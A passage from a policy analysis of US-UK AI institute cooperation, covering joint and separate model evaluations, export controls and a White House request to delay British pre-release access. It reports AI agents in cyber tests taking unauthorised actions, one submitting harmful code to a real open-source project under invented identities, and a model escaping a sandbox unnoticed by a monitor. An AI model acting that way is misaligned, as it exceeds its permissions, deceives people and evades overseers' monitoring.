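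The two governments also want somewhat different things from the Network. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, talked about public trust in the technology. CAISI wrote that it takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. NIST says CAISI's current mandate also includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. Britain can still work with CAISI on measurement methods, but this mandate may make it harder for the two to write standards together as equals.

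### Exchange of talent

There is no public evidence that the institutes have exchanged staff under the deal. The headlines and summaries on the AI Security Institute's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, include no secondment, fellowship or exchange programme with CAISI, its American counterpart. The summaries on NIST's news page for CAISI, which runs to early December, include none either.

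Staff could have moved between the institutes without an announcement, since governments don't publicise every secondment. But in May and June 2026 AISI posted about an agreement with the Australian institute and a joint statement with Germany, so one might expect it to mention a new exchange with its oldest partner. Scientists from both institutes clearly work together, as the paper on agents shows, but they do so while staying in their own jobs, and the clause goes further than that.

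### What each institute published alone

The institutes have published far more separately than together. The table lists some of the models they have tested since the signing and who published the results.

| Model | Developer's country | CAISI alone | AISI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | December 2025 | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | United States | | Spring 2026 | |
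| GPT-5.5 | United States | | Spring 2026 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Summer 2026 | July 2026 | |
| Kimi K3 | China | | | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | | September 2026 | |

In this period, CAISI published assessments only of Chinese models, though it may have tested American ones privately. AISI published on both Chinese and American models. A Chinese model was therefore the natural subject for a joint publication, and choosing one also avoided the awkwardness of a foreign government helping to publicise an American product's weaknesses.

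Some of the institutes' separate work reflects different interests. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it measured mathematics and software engineering as well as cyber skills, and checked how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. AISI would be unlikely to run that last test because freedom of speech is outside its remit.

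AISI has focused more on the strongest American models. It found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish, and it said GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. CAISI is not named on either result. AISI's access to American models before their release later became a subject of dispute.

More surprisingly, both institutes tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 but published their results separately. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives AISI's results and estimates that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Two independent tests can check each other, but only if their methods are similar enough to compare. In the same post, AISI announced plans for its own test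 of Kimi K3 once the weights were public. It published the joint result within days, so the institutes could evidently cooperate more closely at short notice.

### Joint work during the pause

The pause did not stop the institutes from working together. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in the month the United States paused the deal. The Network's points of agreement followed in February and the paper on agents in March, while the AI part of the deal was apparently still on hold. On 23 July, when the deal had still not fully resumed, AISI announced the Network's guidance and the Kimi K3 results. The pause may still have delayed unannounced activities, perhaps including an exchange of staff.

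None of these publications cites the deal as its basis. The Kimi K3 assessment gives no diplomatic basis, and CAISI explained its work in the Network by citing Lutnick's instructions of June 2025 and the American AI Action Plan, which both predate the deal. These omissions are only weak evidence that the deal did not prompt the work, because an American agency had good reason not to mention an agreement that its own government had suspended. Stronger evidence is that the Network had existed since 2024 and both institutes had judged Gray Swan's earlier competition, so the guidance and the paper would probably have appeared without the deal.

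It is less clear whether the deal led to the Kimi K3 test. The institutes had not published a joint evaluation of a model since December 2024, and the deal may have helped to keep them in contact. But the more obvious cause is that the Trump administration needed to know quickly how dangerous Kimi K3 was. The administration was debating what to do about the model, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. CAISI carried out the test even though its head, Chris Fall, resigned at around the same time, after three months in the job.

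An August commentary in Just Security attributed the speed to "clear direction" from the US government, after months of indecision at the top of the Commerce Department. It called for regular joint assessments by close allies, because China would find it harder to dismiss restrictions on its models as American protectionism if other countries had helped produce the evidence. This argument gives Washington a reason to keep testing Chinese models with Britain even if the deal never resumes.

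## Did the 2026 dispute over British access to American models break the pledge?

The dispute did not break the wording of the pledge, because the two governments never promised each other access to AI models. But for some weeks in the autumn of 2026, the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the United States had tested them. That made it harder for the two countries to study "the most advanced model capabilities" together, an aim of the institutes clause. The White House has reportedly dropped the request, and AISI has since reported on a major Anthropic model that it tested before release.

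### Testing by consent

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to change that.

AISI had gained considerable access through goodwill. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. Early access matters because a developer can still change a model's safeguards before launch. Testers who get the model after launch can find the same problems, but people are already using it by then.

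A developer's consent is not enough, however, if its own government objects. In 2026 the American government began to object.

### The June export controls

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). The models were Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had looser safeguards and was for approved users. The department was worried that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

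The restrictions applied to foreign users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) and the site's earlier coverage. Bloomberg described the measure as a block on releasing the models to any foreign national. Taken literally, this would have covered staff at an allied government's testing institute.

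Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so any interruption lasted about six weeks at most. AISI seems to have been an exception, since Mythos 5 was otherwise restricted to selected American organisations.

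The US government kept a say in who got such models. In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their restricted cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation "voluntary".

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that American testing organisations did get access. One of them was METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

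Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Its announcement said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad.

AISI still had some access, because Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards. But AISI missed the chance to examine the model before release and with looser safeguards, when its work could have contributed most.

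The decision may have been related to an accident in AISI's testing. In late July, AI agents in its cyber tests took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project, and made up identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to Ticong.

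Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. AISI paused its own riskiest ones and could resume most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI therefore probably could not have run its full set of cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 before release, whatever the US government wanted. But the accident is at most part of the explanation, because AISI tests for other risks too, and around the same time it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, even though OpenAI rated that model's cyber capability "critical".

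### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported a more direct cause. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

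The senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a government will want to fix its own systems first. It is less clear why testing by a close ally would add much danger, though the Americans could point to AISI's accident in July.

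The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to check because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but did not publish it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. If the policy already existed, American agencies must have reviewed Astra before AISI did, and the policy was about who tests first. If they did not, the policy was newer than the official claimed or had exceptions.

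British officials were concerned even before Politico's report. Some told the Financial Times in early September that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. On the record, the Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic, pointed to the test of Astra, and said no country could tackle these risks alone. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

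The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without falling out with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), The Telegraph attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

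Narayan was about to argue in a speech on 12 October that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, so Britain does not seem to have kept quiet about regulation in return for access.

Accounts of the episode differ on points that affect whether the pledge was broken. Butcher calls the request an order and says it led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. According to Stan, Politico reported only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's access was restored after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the request also led to the decision on Mythos 5.1, the disruption lasted about 40 days.

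### What access has AISI had since?

On 2 December, AISI published its first evidence of renewed early access to an Anthropic model, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's tests included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | AISI's access before release |
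|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly withheld, unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly withheld, unconfirmed |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | Yes |

There is no confirmed case of OpenAI withholding a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the White House request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed the link. On 28 September, while the request was apparently still in force, AISI published another evaluation of Astra.

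It isn't clear when AISI first received Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) says it recorded its observations of an early version on 23 September, the day before Politico's report. An American organisation was therefore already testing the model while the White House wanted AISI to wait. If AISI received the model only after the reported reversal, it had about four weeks with it before release.

The terms are not fully clear either, but AISI had more than ordinary access. It tested Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. One experiment tested whether the model could break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can do. A second program watched the model's actions but could not read its reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded without setting off an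 alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI had used its pre-deployment testing since May to track how easy models are to monitor, and that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than expected. A trend like this is harder to follow if the newest model is missing from the tests.

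AISI and Anthropic also kept working together on the July accident. Each published its own investigation on 23 October, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Was this a broken promise?

The Americans have a strong defence based on the text. The institutes clause does not mention access to models, and the memorandum was neither legally binding nor, apparently, in effect, so Washington could argue that no pledge was in force. The White House had also asked for a delay rather than refusing access outright.

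Another possible but weaker defence is that the request came from the White House and not from CAISI, the British institute's partner. Trump signed the memorandum for the United States, so the White House is at least as responsible as CAISI, an office within the Commerce Department, for honouring it. The distinction is more useful for judging relations between the institutes. On 12 October, a day after the reported reversal, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still named the American institute, under its new name, as a technical authority that AISI works with.

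The British case is that the clause was meant to help the two institutes improve their understanding of the most advanced models together, which they can hardly do if one of them has to wait for access. Even a short wait matters, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. CAISI could have partly made up for the delay by sharing its test results with AISI in the meantime, but there is no public sign that it did.

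The request therefore went against the clause's aim but did not breach any commitment in it. British officials may have seen it similarly, since the complaints reported in the press were about protectionism and did not mention the deal. They might have had a slightly better case under the 2024 partnership, since AISI's notice of it mentioned model access, though the official summary did not.

### Can AISI depend less on American goodwill?

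The most direct remedy would be a law requiring developers to let AISI test their models, perhaps as a condition of selling them in Britain. Such a condition would probably not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A British law also could not lift an American export ban. AISI has said it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wants to help the industry agree on best practice.

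Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI valuable even without early access. They propose that it help build up British companies that test AI, by setting requirements that the national accreditation service could certify against. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, could become the industry standard, and evaluators in the United States already use it. They also want AISI to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They concede that the work with companies would need a wider mandate, and warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. The plan would give AISI plenty to do if access stopped again, but would not replace tests whose results developers can act on before release.

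AISI has also made agreements with other governments. In May 2026 it agreed with Australia's institute to work on best practices in evaluation and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on developing advanced AI safely. Both came before the September request, so neither was a response to it.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October, two days after the reported reversal. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will share information about advanced models, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. They will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". The plan to explore coordinated evaluation is closer to a promise of joint testing than anything in the clause with the United States.

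These partners can give AISI research findings and collaborators, but not unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Allies might have more influence in Washington if they asked for access together. But the American argument for testing first is that the companies are American, and that argument would apply to every ally.
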